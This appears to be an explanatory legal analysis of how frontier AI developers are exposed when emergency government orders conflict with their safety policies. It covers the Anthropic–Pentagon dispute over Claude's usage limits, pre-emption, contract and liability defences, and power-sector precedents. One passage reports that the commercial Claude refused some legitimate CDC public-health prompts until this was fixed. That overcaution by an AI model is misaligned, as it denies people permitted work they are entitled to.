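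A company that breaks a promise because of an unexpected order has not necessarily deceived anyone. If it had tested every modified model for two weeks and intended to continue, its statement was true when it made it, and the later order does not change that. Investors suing for securities fraud would generally also have to prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

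The company's position is weaker if it leaves the old statement on its website after releasing the patch, because new customers would then be relying on something the company knew was no longer true. Its position is also weaker if it later announces that it followed its framework throughout. Under the state laws, that announcement could be a separate violation with its own penalty, and the good-faith exception would not protect a company that knew the announcement was false.

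Since June 2026, it has also become harder for a frontier developer to say that it could not have foreseen an emergency order. A company that still promises unconditionally never to release an untested model is leaving out the possibility of such an order, which a careful customer might want to know about. That omission alone may not be deceptive, because most customers understand that companies must obey the law. But a customer could make a stronger case if internal documents showed that the company had planned to drop its tests whenever officials asked.

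The safest course is to correct the public statement on the day of the release and tell customers that testing is still under way. This has little downside unless the order forbids it.

### What would 20 days cost?

Suppose the two-week test reveals a problem that takes another week to fix. The developer then needs 21 days, but the order allows only one, so the conflict lasts 20 days. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act is in force, the order bars public access to the model without a particular safeguard, and each day of disobeying the order or breaking the policy counts as one violation.

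| What the developer does | Maximum federal penalty over 20 days |
|---|---|
| Releases the patch at once, before finishing the tests | 20 × $1 million = $20 million for breaking the policy |
| Leaves the faulty model in service until the tests are finished | 20 × $10 million = $200 million for disobeying the order |
| Takes the model offline until the tests are finished | None |

The bill allows the last option, going offline, because the Secretary can restrict a model but cannot order a repair. The developer has to choose between $20 million and $200 million only if it keeps the model in service. If another law let officials order the patch itself, going offline would not be enough, but that law would set the penalties for refusing, and they might be quite different.

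The $20 million figure is based on the breach continuing every day until the tests are finished. A developer could argue that it broke its policy only once, when it released the patch, and owes at most $1 million. An enforcer could argue for more than $20 million if the developer skipped an outside review as well as the tests. The maximum penalty for obeying would equal the maximum for refusing only if the developer broke ten separate promises every day.

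State penalties would narrow the gap but not close it. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the state laws do not count each day as a new violation, so if three states each treated the release as a single first violation, they could add at most $3 million. On the harshest reading, each day would be a new violation, so California could seek $20 million, and New York and Illinois $58 million each. With the federal penalty, the total would be $156 million, which is still less than $200 million. That total is possible only if all three state duties are in force and the federal law does not pre-empt them.

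These figures are maximums, and courts could impose much less. Executives could also go to prison for wilfully refusing an order, whereas none of the four texts makes it a crime to break a safety policy. Considering penalties alone, a company would almost always do better to obey. But private claims have no comparable cap. If the untested patch destroyed records worth $100,000 at each of 5,000 business customers, the losses would total $500 million.

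## What if the government orders something the developer considers unsafe?

In the case of the 24-hour patch, the official and the developer both want a safer model but disagree about speed. The conflict is harder when an official orders a developer to loosen a safeguard and the developer believes that doing so could hurt people. There is no public record of a binding order of this kind to a frontier developer. The US Defense Department came close in February 2026, when it demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models and threatened to compel it. Anthropic refused, and two federal courts have since disagreed about much of what the government did next.

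A government may have good reason to order a developer to loosen a safeguard. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. During an outbreak, refusals like these could lead to deaths, and an official might reasonably order the developer to stop them immediately. The official would know more than the developer about the outbreak but less about what else the model might do without the safeguard.

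The likeliest source of authority for such an order today is the Defense Production Act, though nobody has tested whether it reaches so far.

### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, always used it under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

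The company thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a technical judgment about its own product. Its main argument about surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. That is partly a view about what the law should be, and a developer has no special authority on that question.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive defence systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the restrictions.

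Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that the supply-chain designation had never before been applied to an American company. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act and signed the formal papers on 3 March. The papers were narrower than his announcement. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says they covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of contracts with the department.

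### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the Washington ruling in detail.

| | District court, San Francisco | Court of appeals, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
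| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Could officials act before hearing Anthropic? | No, because they showed no urgency | Yes, because they had a legitimate need to act quickly |
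| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because of the contract dispute |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum written after the public announcements. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

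The majority of the appeals court in Washington held that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. On that reading, a safeguard can itself make its developer a security risk. The court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the 2018 Act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

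Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work.

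The Washington ruling matters more for emergency directions because challenges under the two bills in Congress would go either to that appeals court or to the district court below it, which must follow its rulings.

### Why a procurement dispute is different

Anthropic and the Defense Department were arguing as supplier and customer. No law required Anthropic to sell on the department's terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A regulator's safety order binds even a company that has never sold anything to the government, and it should rest on a finding that the product endangers the public. Hegseth made no finding that Claude endangered its public users.

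The two limits were also in Anthropic's usage policy, the terms that customers accept, and not in the safety framework that California law makes binding, so dropping them would probably not have exposed Anthropic to a penalty in California. The dispute therefore provides little evidence of how a court would treat a developer whose framework conflicts with a government order. It is good evidence of how officials and judges behave when the government cites national security and a company still refuses to loosen a safeguard.

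The government has a serious case. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued in a brief supporting the department that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters can replace a president but not Amodei. A company's policy isn't law, and its board can change it. One official also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the department call them in real time to request exceptions, an arrangement a commander could reasonably find unacceptable.

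The case against the government is about how it used its power. At a single meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. These can hardly both be true, which suggests he was choosing between forms of pressure. MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that 17 former officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the appeals court that its ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour.

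Three months after the designation, the Commerce Department used export controls against the same company in response to a reported jailbreak. Judge Lin's finding does not show that Commerce shared the Pentagon's motives, but a developer with that history has good reason to want to see the evidence for an order before obeying it.

### What can the developer do?

Suppose an official orders a developer to switch off a classifier that blocks requests for attack code, so that a federal agency can use the model without interruption. The developer's tests suggest that outsiders could then get attack code too.

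If the developer obeys, it avoids penalties and keeps the government as a customer. Other people bear the danger, and nobody can recall attack code once it has spread. The developer may also violate its own safety framework.

The developer could obey under protest, putting its objection and test results in writing. This doesn't help anyone harmed in the meantime, but it creates a record for a later lawsuit and supports a plea for leniency. Protesting publicly risks retaliation. According to Judge Lin, officials punished Anthropic largely because it had aired the dispute in the press. A private protest avoids that risk but leaves the public unaware of the danger.

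The developer could ask a court for a stay, which would suspend the order while judges considered it. Anthropic's case suggests that a stay might not come in time for a 24-hour deadline. Lin granted a preliminary injunction after 17 days, which is fast for a court, and then delayed its effect for another week. The injunction's scope was also unclear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that, on one view, it did not affect the designation under the second statute.

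The appeals court took 28 days to refuse a stay. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. A developer told to remove a safeguard could point to a danger to the public, which should weigh more than lost revenue. But the judges would have to believe the developer over the officials about security, which the judges in this case were reluctant to do.

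Anthropic refused, which was lawful because it was only turning down contract terms. It still estimated that it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue, in 2026 if all the measures stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The injunction prevented much of the damage, and the appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company might not survive the wait for the courts. Refusing a binding order would be riskier, because it can bring daily fines or, under the Defense Production Act, a year in prison.

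Finally, the developer could withdraw the product. If it withdraws the model from everyone, its other customers lose a service over a dispute they had no part in. If it withdraws the model only from the government, officials may retaliate. Trump, for example, threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. Withdrawal may also achieve little. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down copies of Claude already running on defence systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was excluded.

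### What legal limits apply?

**Statutory authority** is usually the developer's best argument, because a judge can decide it by reading the statute, without second-guessing officials about the danger. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and Lin struck the order down. The argument would be just as strong if an official cited a power to restrict models as authority to loosen a safeguard. It is less certain where the statute's wording is broad, as Anthropic found with the word "manipulate". TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, argued more ambitiously that the designation lacked an "intelligible principle", the minimum guidance Congress must give when it delegates power. That argument is unlikely to succeed, since the Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute on this ground in 1935.

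Officials must normally also give reasons supported by evidence. Anthropic and the 17 former officials both argued that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards. That argument is strong when the record is as thin as it was in San Francisco, but much weaker before judges who treat uncertainty about AI as evidence of risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Every frontier model is unpredictable to some degree, so that reasoning could justify an order against any developer. Under some powers, including export controls and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, a developer may be unable to argue at all that officials found their reasons after deciding.

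The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of **due process** generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of something important. Both courts accepted that officials may act first in an urgent case, but they disagreed about whether this case was urgent. A due process argument is therefore weak in a real emergency. It is stronger if officials have been negotiating for months, or if the danger lies in a future model that they could decline to install. A company that wins on this argument may still be bound by the order. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court held that the Pentagon should have heard Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, before labelling it a military company, but left the label in place while the department reconsidered.

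Developers can make several free speech arguments. Anthropic claimed retaliation, which requires proof that its criticism was a substantial motive for the government's action. The claim succeeded in one court and failed in the other, and it would not help a developer that had never criticised anyone.

In *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), the Cato Institute and others made the bolder argument that the safeguards themselves are protected expression. Lin decided the case on other grounds. American courts have treated computer code as speech, but have also let governments regulate what the code does. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016, after a judge ordered it to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another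 way, and the court never ruled on the objection.

The compelled speech argument seems strongest against an order to change what a model tells people about politics, and weakest against an order about working attack code. It could also make it harder to require safeguards, because if an order to remove one is compelled speech, a developer could say the same about a law that requires it to add one.

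The Fifth Amendment also requires **compensation** when the government takes private property for public use. Anthropic made no such claim in its San Francisco lawsuit. The claim is weak against a short suspension or an order to stop a dangerous activity, which governments have long been able to halt without paying. It is stronger if officials take a copy of a model's weights, because courts treat trade secrets as property. But compensation usually comes years later, and claiming it does not stop the order.

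### Would protection make developers too obedient?

A developer that can be sued for obeying an order has a reason to ask whether the order is lawful. If Congress removed that risk and kept the penalties for refusing, the company's lawyers would have little reason to object. Officials would know this and might take less care over what they ordered.

This effect is easy to exaggerate. The FRONTIER Act's penalties already give companies a reason to obey, so most would obey anyway. Fear of lawsuits also doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's refusal. Amodei wrote about what the technology could safely do, and the company said that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. According to Hegseth, other suppliers faced the same demand and raised no such concerns. They had no special protection from lawsuits either. Legal protection would probably matter most to a company that had doubts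 about an order but no strong conviction.

The harm from obeying too readily depends on the order. Shutting down a model interrupts service to the developer's customers for a while, but removing a safeguard may endanger people who have never used the model, and the developer may be the only party with the test results that would have revealed the danger. Resistance is therefore more valuable, and blanket protection harder to justify, when an order loosens safeguards.

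Congress could protect developers only when they obey *lawful* orders, which would leave them some reason to resist unlawful ones. But a company might then have to predict within hours how a court would rule on urgency and motive. After six months of litigation, two federal courts had reached opposite answers on both questions.

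## Would existing law already protect a developer that obeys?

A developer that obeys an emergency order already has good defences against most business customers, and a reasonable one against a state that tries to penalise it for breaking its safety policy. It is more exposed to people outside its contracts, who can still sue over how it carried out the order.

Whether existing law protects the developer depends largely on what caused the loss. Suppose officials order a patch within 24 hours. The developer takes its model offline for an hour to install the patch, which leaves a clinic without its booking assistant. The patch then erases a law firm's files because an engineer skipped a ten-minute check. Attackers had also used the original fault to rob a bank a week before the order. The developer could not have obeyed without interrupting the clinic's service. But it had time to run the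 check, and the bank's loss had nothing to do with the order.

A fault that only the full two-week test would have caught is harder to classify. The developer could not have found it without disobeying, so the resulting harm seems as unavoidable as the clinic's lost hour, provided the developer did all the testing it could in a day. Expert witnesses could dispute at length how much testing was possible in that time.

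### When a state seeks a penalty

The developer's main defence would be pre-emption, which Congress sometimes writes into a statute expressly. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held 7–2 that an express pre-emption clause in the federal pesticide statute barred claims over a missing cancer warning, according to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Without such a clause, a developer would usually have to show that it could not obey both federal and state law.

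The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). Two women sued the makers of a generic stomach drug after taking it for several years and developing a severe neurological disorder. State law required the manufacturers to use a stronger warning, but federal rules required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. The Court held that federal law pre-empted the women's claims because the manufacturers could not have changed the label on their own, even though they could have asked the Food and Drug Administration for help. By the same reasoning, California could not argue that a developer should have asked the Commerce Secretary for two more weeks.

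Two years later, in Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett, the Court threw out a verdict of more than $21 million awarded to a woman after a generic painkiller left her disfigured and nearly blind. The lower court had reasoned that the manufacturer could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because it would make the impossibility defence almost meaningless (opinion on FindLaw).

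These cases help a developer most if the order requires it to release the patch. They help less if, as under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can comply by staying offline until its tests are finished. The developer would cite Bartlett to argue that it need not leave the market. The state would reply that a two-week pause is not leaving the market, and that the drug company in Bartlett had no lawful way to sell its product. The state probably has the better argument.

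A more serious weakness is that the developer wrote the promise it is breaking and may be able to change it. In an earlier case, Wyeth v. Levine, the Court allowed a claim against a brand-name drug company because federal rules let the company strengthen its warning without waiting for approval. A developer whose board can add an emergency exception to its policy in an afternoon looks more like the brand-name company than the generic one. A developer with time to amend its policy before releasing the patch would be unwise to rely on pre-emption instead.

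The case for pre-emption is stronger when the state statute itself sets the duty. No board can amend New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, so a valid federal order forbidding the report would have to override the deadline.

But the order must have a proper legal basis. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) that only the Constitution, a valid federal statute or a treaty can displace state law. A phone call from the White House would not be enough, nor would a letter that exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. An order from the European Commission would not displace California's law either.

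Pre-emption also cannot resolve a conflict between two federal duties. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a developer facing a federal penalty for breaking its policy would have to argue that Congress meant an emergency order to override the policy. That is a sensible reading, but the bill has no express provision for it.

### When a customer loses service

California law governs the standard business contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI use with American customers. Section 1511 of the California Civil Code excuses a failure or delay in performance caused "by the operation of law", even if the contract provides otherwise. In Baird v. Wendt Enterprises (1967), a new building code had made a planned apartment-hotel impossible to build. Each side had apparently gambled that the other would be blamed for letting the old permit expire, but the court still excused the party that could not perform.

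Courts elsewhere in the United States often look to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Section 264, quoted in Reed Smith's *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020), covers a party whose performance becomes impracticable because it must comply with a "domestic or foreign" government order. If the obstacle is temporary, section 269 only suspends the duty to perform, as the law firm Seyfarth explains. The developer's duty would therefore be suspended during an 18-day shutdown, and it would have to restore service afterward.

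A customer could challenge this defence by arguing that the developer should have seen the order coming. Reed Smith describes the doctrine as one for parties with little or no reason to expect the change, and few frontier developers could claim to be in that position after June 2026.

The customer could also blame the developer for the order. Section 261 of the Restatement excuses a party only if the obstacle arose "without his fault", as quoted in *Impracticability (Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions)*. According to an excerpt from Alexi, a California appeal court noted in 2001 that the defence is traditionally unavailable to a party whose own act created the obstacle, but did not decide the point. A developer that ignored a known flaw in its safeguards would have a much weaker defence than one surprised by a new jailbreak.

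Contract law may still protect the developer if the order later turns out to be unlawful. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code excuses a seller that complied with an order in good faith, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". Access to a chatbot is not a sale of goods, but a court could apply the rule by analogy.

For most business customers, the contract's own terms would apply before any of these doctrines. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend service if it "reasonably believes" that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, and exclude liability for the resulting losses. For an American customer whom the order did not cover, Anthropic could rely on another part of the clause, which allows suspension if providing the service would become materially more expensive, as it might well if Anthropic had to check every user's nationality. Terms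 like these may help explain why Legion LegalTech sued the government and not Anthropic.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement allows suspension when the law requires it, which leaves less room for a reasonable mistake. But its force majeure clause, which excuses a party for events outside its control, mentions "governmental action". Anthropic's equivalent refers only to circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control.

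A clause's wording could matter in some courts. Bloomberg Government's *NY Courts Offer Little Escape for Contracts Upended by Tariffs* reports that New York courts read catch-all wording narrowly, while clauses focused on government action have occasionally worked. In 2022, however, the federal appeals court in New York excused a party under a "reasonable control" clause, according to the law firm Curtis (2022).

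Under either contract, an official's informal request is a weaker excuse than an order. Courts often apply clauses about acts of government only to acts that make performance illegal or impossible, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But in Harriscom v. Harris, a 1993 appeal decision available from Justia, the judges called the government "an irresistible force" in a dispute over goods that officials considered military and were determined to keep in the country. A company under the kind of pressure that Anthropic faced on the afternoon of 12 June could cite that phrase to support its excuse.

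If the patch itself harms the customer, both contracts exclude indirect losses and generally cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. In the earlier example, 5,000 customers each lost records worth $100,000. If each had paid $20,000 in fees, the cap would reduce total damages from $500 million to $100 million. Anthropic could argue that it owed nothing for the records, because its terms also exclude lost data.

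OpenAI's liability limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Its customers would therefore try to show that releasing an untested patch was grossly negligent. An order to release the patch within a day would be a good defence, unless OpenAI had skipped checks it had time to run.

### When someone is injured

The contract's limits do not bind a person who never accepted it. In American injury law, obeying a regulation is usually evidence, but not proof, that a company took care. Courts treat most safety rules as minimum standards, because a regulator may have considered only one danger while the company knew of others. An emergency order is a better excuse than an ordinary rule, since the company had no choice about what officials ordered, but a jury could still find that the company was careless in matters the order left to it.

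Pre-emption can help here too, since PLIVA and Bartlett were both injury cases. If the injured person complains that the developer should have tested the patch for two weeks, but a valid federal order required release in one day, the developer could not have done both. This is its best defence to harm that the order made unavoidable. That defence would not help with the law firm's files, because the order did not prevent the ten-minute check.

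Government contractors have a further defence, which the Supreme Court established in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the federal contract required it to open outward. The Court held that a manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers.

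In Hencely, decided in April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court kept that defence narrow. A Taliban operative employed through the military contractor Fluor set off a bomb at an American air base in Afghanistan, and a soldier injured in the attack sued Fluor for supervising the operative badly. The Court ruled 6–3 that federal law did not block the claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision. It repeated an example from Boyle, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. The manufacturer can be sued for leaving out a safety feature, since it could have included the feature and still met the contract.

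An order to patch a model within 24 hours is much like the order for the air conditioner, because it specifies a result and leaves the method to the developer. An order to install a particular classifier, or switch one off, is closer to the helicopter hatch. The developer would also need to have warned officials about the dangers, so a written objection with test results attached could be valuable.

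But Boyle may not apply to a developer that has no government contract. The developer could argue that it makes little sense to protect a company that agreed to build a hatch but not one that had no choice. The majority in Hencely, however, was reluctant to extend contractors' defences without a statute.

Obeying an unlawful order is riskier still. Under Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction (1940), a contractor that does what the government asked is protected from liability only if the government validly authorized the work. The Hencely opinion also cites the case of Captain Little, who seized a Danish ship on the orders of the Secretary of the Navy. In 1804 the Court made him pay damages because the orders exceeded the President's statutory authority, although he had acted with "pure intention". That rule would be harsh on a developer that must obey a provisional order at once and may never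 get a court to decide whether the order was lawful.

Someone harmed by a shutdown generally has a weaker claim than someone harmed by a patch. A patient at the clinic would have to show that the developer owed her a duty to keep its model running, and courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial losses from an interrupted service. If the order required the shutdown, pre-emption should defeat the rest of her claim. Pre-emption would not excuse damage the developer could have avoided, such as deleting files while switching the model off, or perhaps cutting off a hospital that the order did not cover.

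### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), a bill on liability for AI products, would largely put the usual rule about compliance with regulations into federal law. A court could consider a product's compliance with a safety statute or regulation but could still find the product defective. The bill does not mention orders addressed to a single company, so a developer would have to argue that obeying one counts as complying with the statute that authorizes it.

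Breaking a safety statute or regulation would have a much stronger effect, because the product would automatically count as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. An injured person might argue that a patch released in breach of SB 53 is defective for this reason. The developer would reply that SB 53 regulates how a company behaves and sets no standard for the product. If that reply failed, a developer that obeyed an order could be worse off than it is today.

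The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could remove the 12-month caps. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. But a person who claims that a design was defective would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative was available when the developer released the product, and a developer that had only a day to work could argue that there was none.

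### Product liability in Europe

EU law makes compliance a full defence in some cases. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and AI systems, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under its strict liability rule, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the producer was careless (Clyde & Co, *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments*, 2026). The producer is not liable if it proves that the product's compliance with legal requirements caused the defect.

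The defence fits well if an authority required a particular feature and that feature caused the injury. It fits the 24-hour patch less well, because the order set a deadline but did not require the fault. The developer would have to persuade the court that the deadline made the fault unavoidable. It is also unclear whether an order addressed to one company counts as a "legal requirement". An order under the EU's AI Act probably would, but an American order might not.

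The injured person could even use the order against the developer, because courts must consider a recall or other safety intervention by an authority when they decide whether a product is defective. A developer that waits also risks liability, because a producer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes, so the law firm could not use it to recover the value of its files.

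In Britain, a claimant would probably have to rely on contract or negligence. Clyde & Co reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, concluded in July that standalone software is unlikely to fall under the country's strict product-liability statute. In a negligence case, the judge would probably look at the developer's testing and safeguards, and the order would help explain why the testing was so short.

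### When an investor sues

A securities fraud claim concerns what the company said, so an order to act does not excuse a false statement. The order may still defeat the claim, because the investor must show that the misstatement caused the loss. If the shares fell after officials shut down the company's main product, the company would argue that the order caused the loss. The investor would answer that the company had concealed weak safeguards and that the order only exposed them.

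Shareholders could instead accuse the directors of harming the company by obeying. American courts rarely second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith, so a board that obeyed a binding order backed by daily fines should be fairly safe. Directors who had ignored earlier warnings about the model would have more trouble, but obeying the order would have little to do with it.

### A gap in the law, or the cost of proving a defence?

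If customers or investors sue, the remaining risk is mainly the cost and uncertainty of litigation. For some injured people's claims, the law itself has a gap, because a developer may have no defence if the order was invalid or if Boyle covers only contractors. A state penalty raises both problems, since pre-emption does not cover every order and it is uncertain how a court would apply the impossibility test to a promise the company wrote itself. A developer's liability for carrying out the order carelessly, or for the original fault, is not really a gap, because the order required neither.

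Even a good defence can take years to establish. Mutual Pharmaceutical escaped the $21 million verdict against it more than eight years after Karen Bartlett received her prescription. The soldier in Hencely was injured in 2016, and in 2026 the Supreme Court decided only that federal law did not block his claim.

AI companies' contracts send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually quicker than court but may produce inconsistent results. When the same lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims, OpenAI's agreement groups them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator for each batch. The 5,000 customers would fill 100 batches, and the arbitrators could disagree about the same order.

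| Claimant | Main defence | Strength | Remaining gap | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State enforcing a safety-policy law | Pre-emption | Strong if the developer truly cannot obey both; weaker if it can amend its policy or wait offline | Requests, foreign orders and conflicts between federal duties | Law and uncertainty |
| Business customer whose service stopped | Suspension clause; impracticability | Strong | Customers the order did not cover; orders the developer brought on itself | Mostly uncertainty and cost |
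| Business customer harmed by a patch | Contract limits on damages | Fairly strong | Gross negligence, under some contracts | Mostly uncertainty and cost |
| Person injured by a patch, US | Pre-emption; perhaps Boyle | Moderate for unavoidable harm; none for careless execution | Invalid orders; developers without a government contract | Mostly the law |
| Person injured by a shutdown, US | No duty to keep the service running; pre-emption | Fairly strong | Invalid orders; shutdowns wider than the order required | Law and uncertainty |
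| Individual injured in the EU | Defect due to legal requirements | Strong if the order dictated the defect; doubtful if it only set a deadline | American orders may not count | Law and uncertainty |
| Investor | Statement was true when made; the order caused the loss | Fairly strong | Statements the company failed to correct | Mostly cost |

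## How have other industries protected companies that obey emergency orders?

American electricity law has the closest parallel to the 24-hour patch. Since 2015, breaking an environmental law has not counted as a violation when a power company has to do so to obey a federal emergency order. Clauses in American defence and health law, and in Australia's law on critical infrastructure, bar claims for damages instead. All of them can leave losses with people who had no say in the order, and only one comes with a fund to compensate them.

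### Orders to keep a power plant running

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, the Secretary of Energy may order a company to generate power, deliver it or connect its lines to another company's during a war or an emergency such as a sudden shortage of electricity. The Secretary can act without notice or a hearing. But a power plant's permits limit how many hours it may run or how much it may pollute, and an order to run can push it over those limits.

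Before 2015, the Act had no rule about whether an emergency order or environmental law took priority. An owner that obeyed the order could face legal action from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the state or, under most environmental laws, an ordinary citizen, according to *Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act of 2012*, a report by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2012). The committee had held a hearing on the problem in May 2012, published as *The American Energy Initiative, Part 19* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013). Its chairman, Fred Upton, compared the owner to a driver whom one police officer tells to speed up while another waits down the street to write a ticket. All four members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power sales, agreed that an owner should not have to choose which law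 to break.

### What happened to Mirant

Supporters of a change relied on two cases, both involving the power company Mirant, later renamed GenOn. GenOn was also the "driving force" behind the bill, according to an article on the campaign website of Mike Doyle, one of the bill's sponsors.

Mirant's Potrero plant in San Francisco had a permit to run for up to 877 hours a year. During California's electricity shortage, a section 202(c) order required certain generators to supply the state's grid operator from 14 December 2000 to 7 February 2001. The operator then told Mirant it would need Potrero to exceed its limit during 2001. Mirant got approval from the local air-quality district in March and from the EPA in April. The city and several environmental groups sued Mirant anyway, and the company settled.

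Mirant's Potomac River plant burned coal in Alexandria, Virginia, and supplied central Washington. Virginia's regulators found that its pollution could exceed national air-quality limits nearby, and Mirant shut it down on 24 August 2005. Washington's utility commission feared blackouts in a district that includes the White House and the Capitol. On 20 December, the Secretary of Energy ordered Mirant to run the plant in limited circumstances and to avoid breaching the air-quality limits as far as possible (Department of Energy, 2006). Mirant proposed two ways to comply, and in January the Department of Energy told it to use one of them for the time being. The EPA issued its own compliance order in June 2006.

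On 23 February 2007 the plant exceeded a three-hour pollution limit, and Virginia later fined Mirant $30,000. The emergency order expired on 1 July 2007, and the Department of Energy saw no need to extend it.

Neither case clearly shows a company being punished for obeying an emergency order. At Potrero, the alleged violations came after the order had expired, as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce acknowledged. In the Potomac River case, the committee said Mirant was fined because it obeyed the order, but Gina McCarthy of the EPA told the hearing that Virginia had found the company could have obeyed it without exceeding the limit. If she was right, neither the state nor the city took action against Mirant for something the order required.

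The conflict was still a real possibility. McCarthy accepted that an administrative order from the EPA does not legally stop a citizen from suing, and the EPA had taken about six months to issue the one for the Potomac River plant. But Congress acted mainly to address a risk that had cost one company a small fine and a settlement, so the lack of past cases involving AI developers is a weak argument against dealing with the problem early.

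### What Congress changed in 2015

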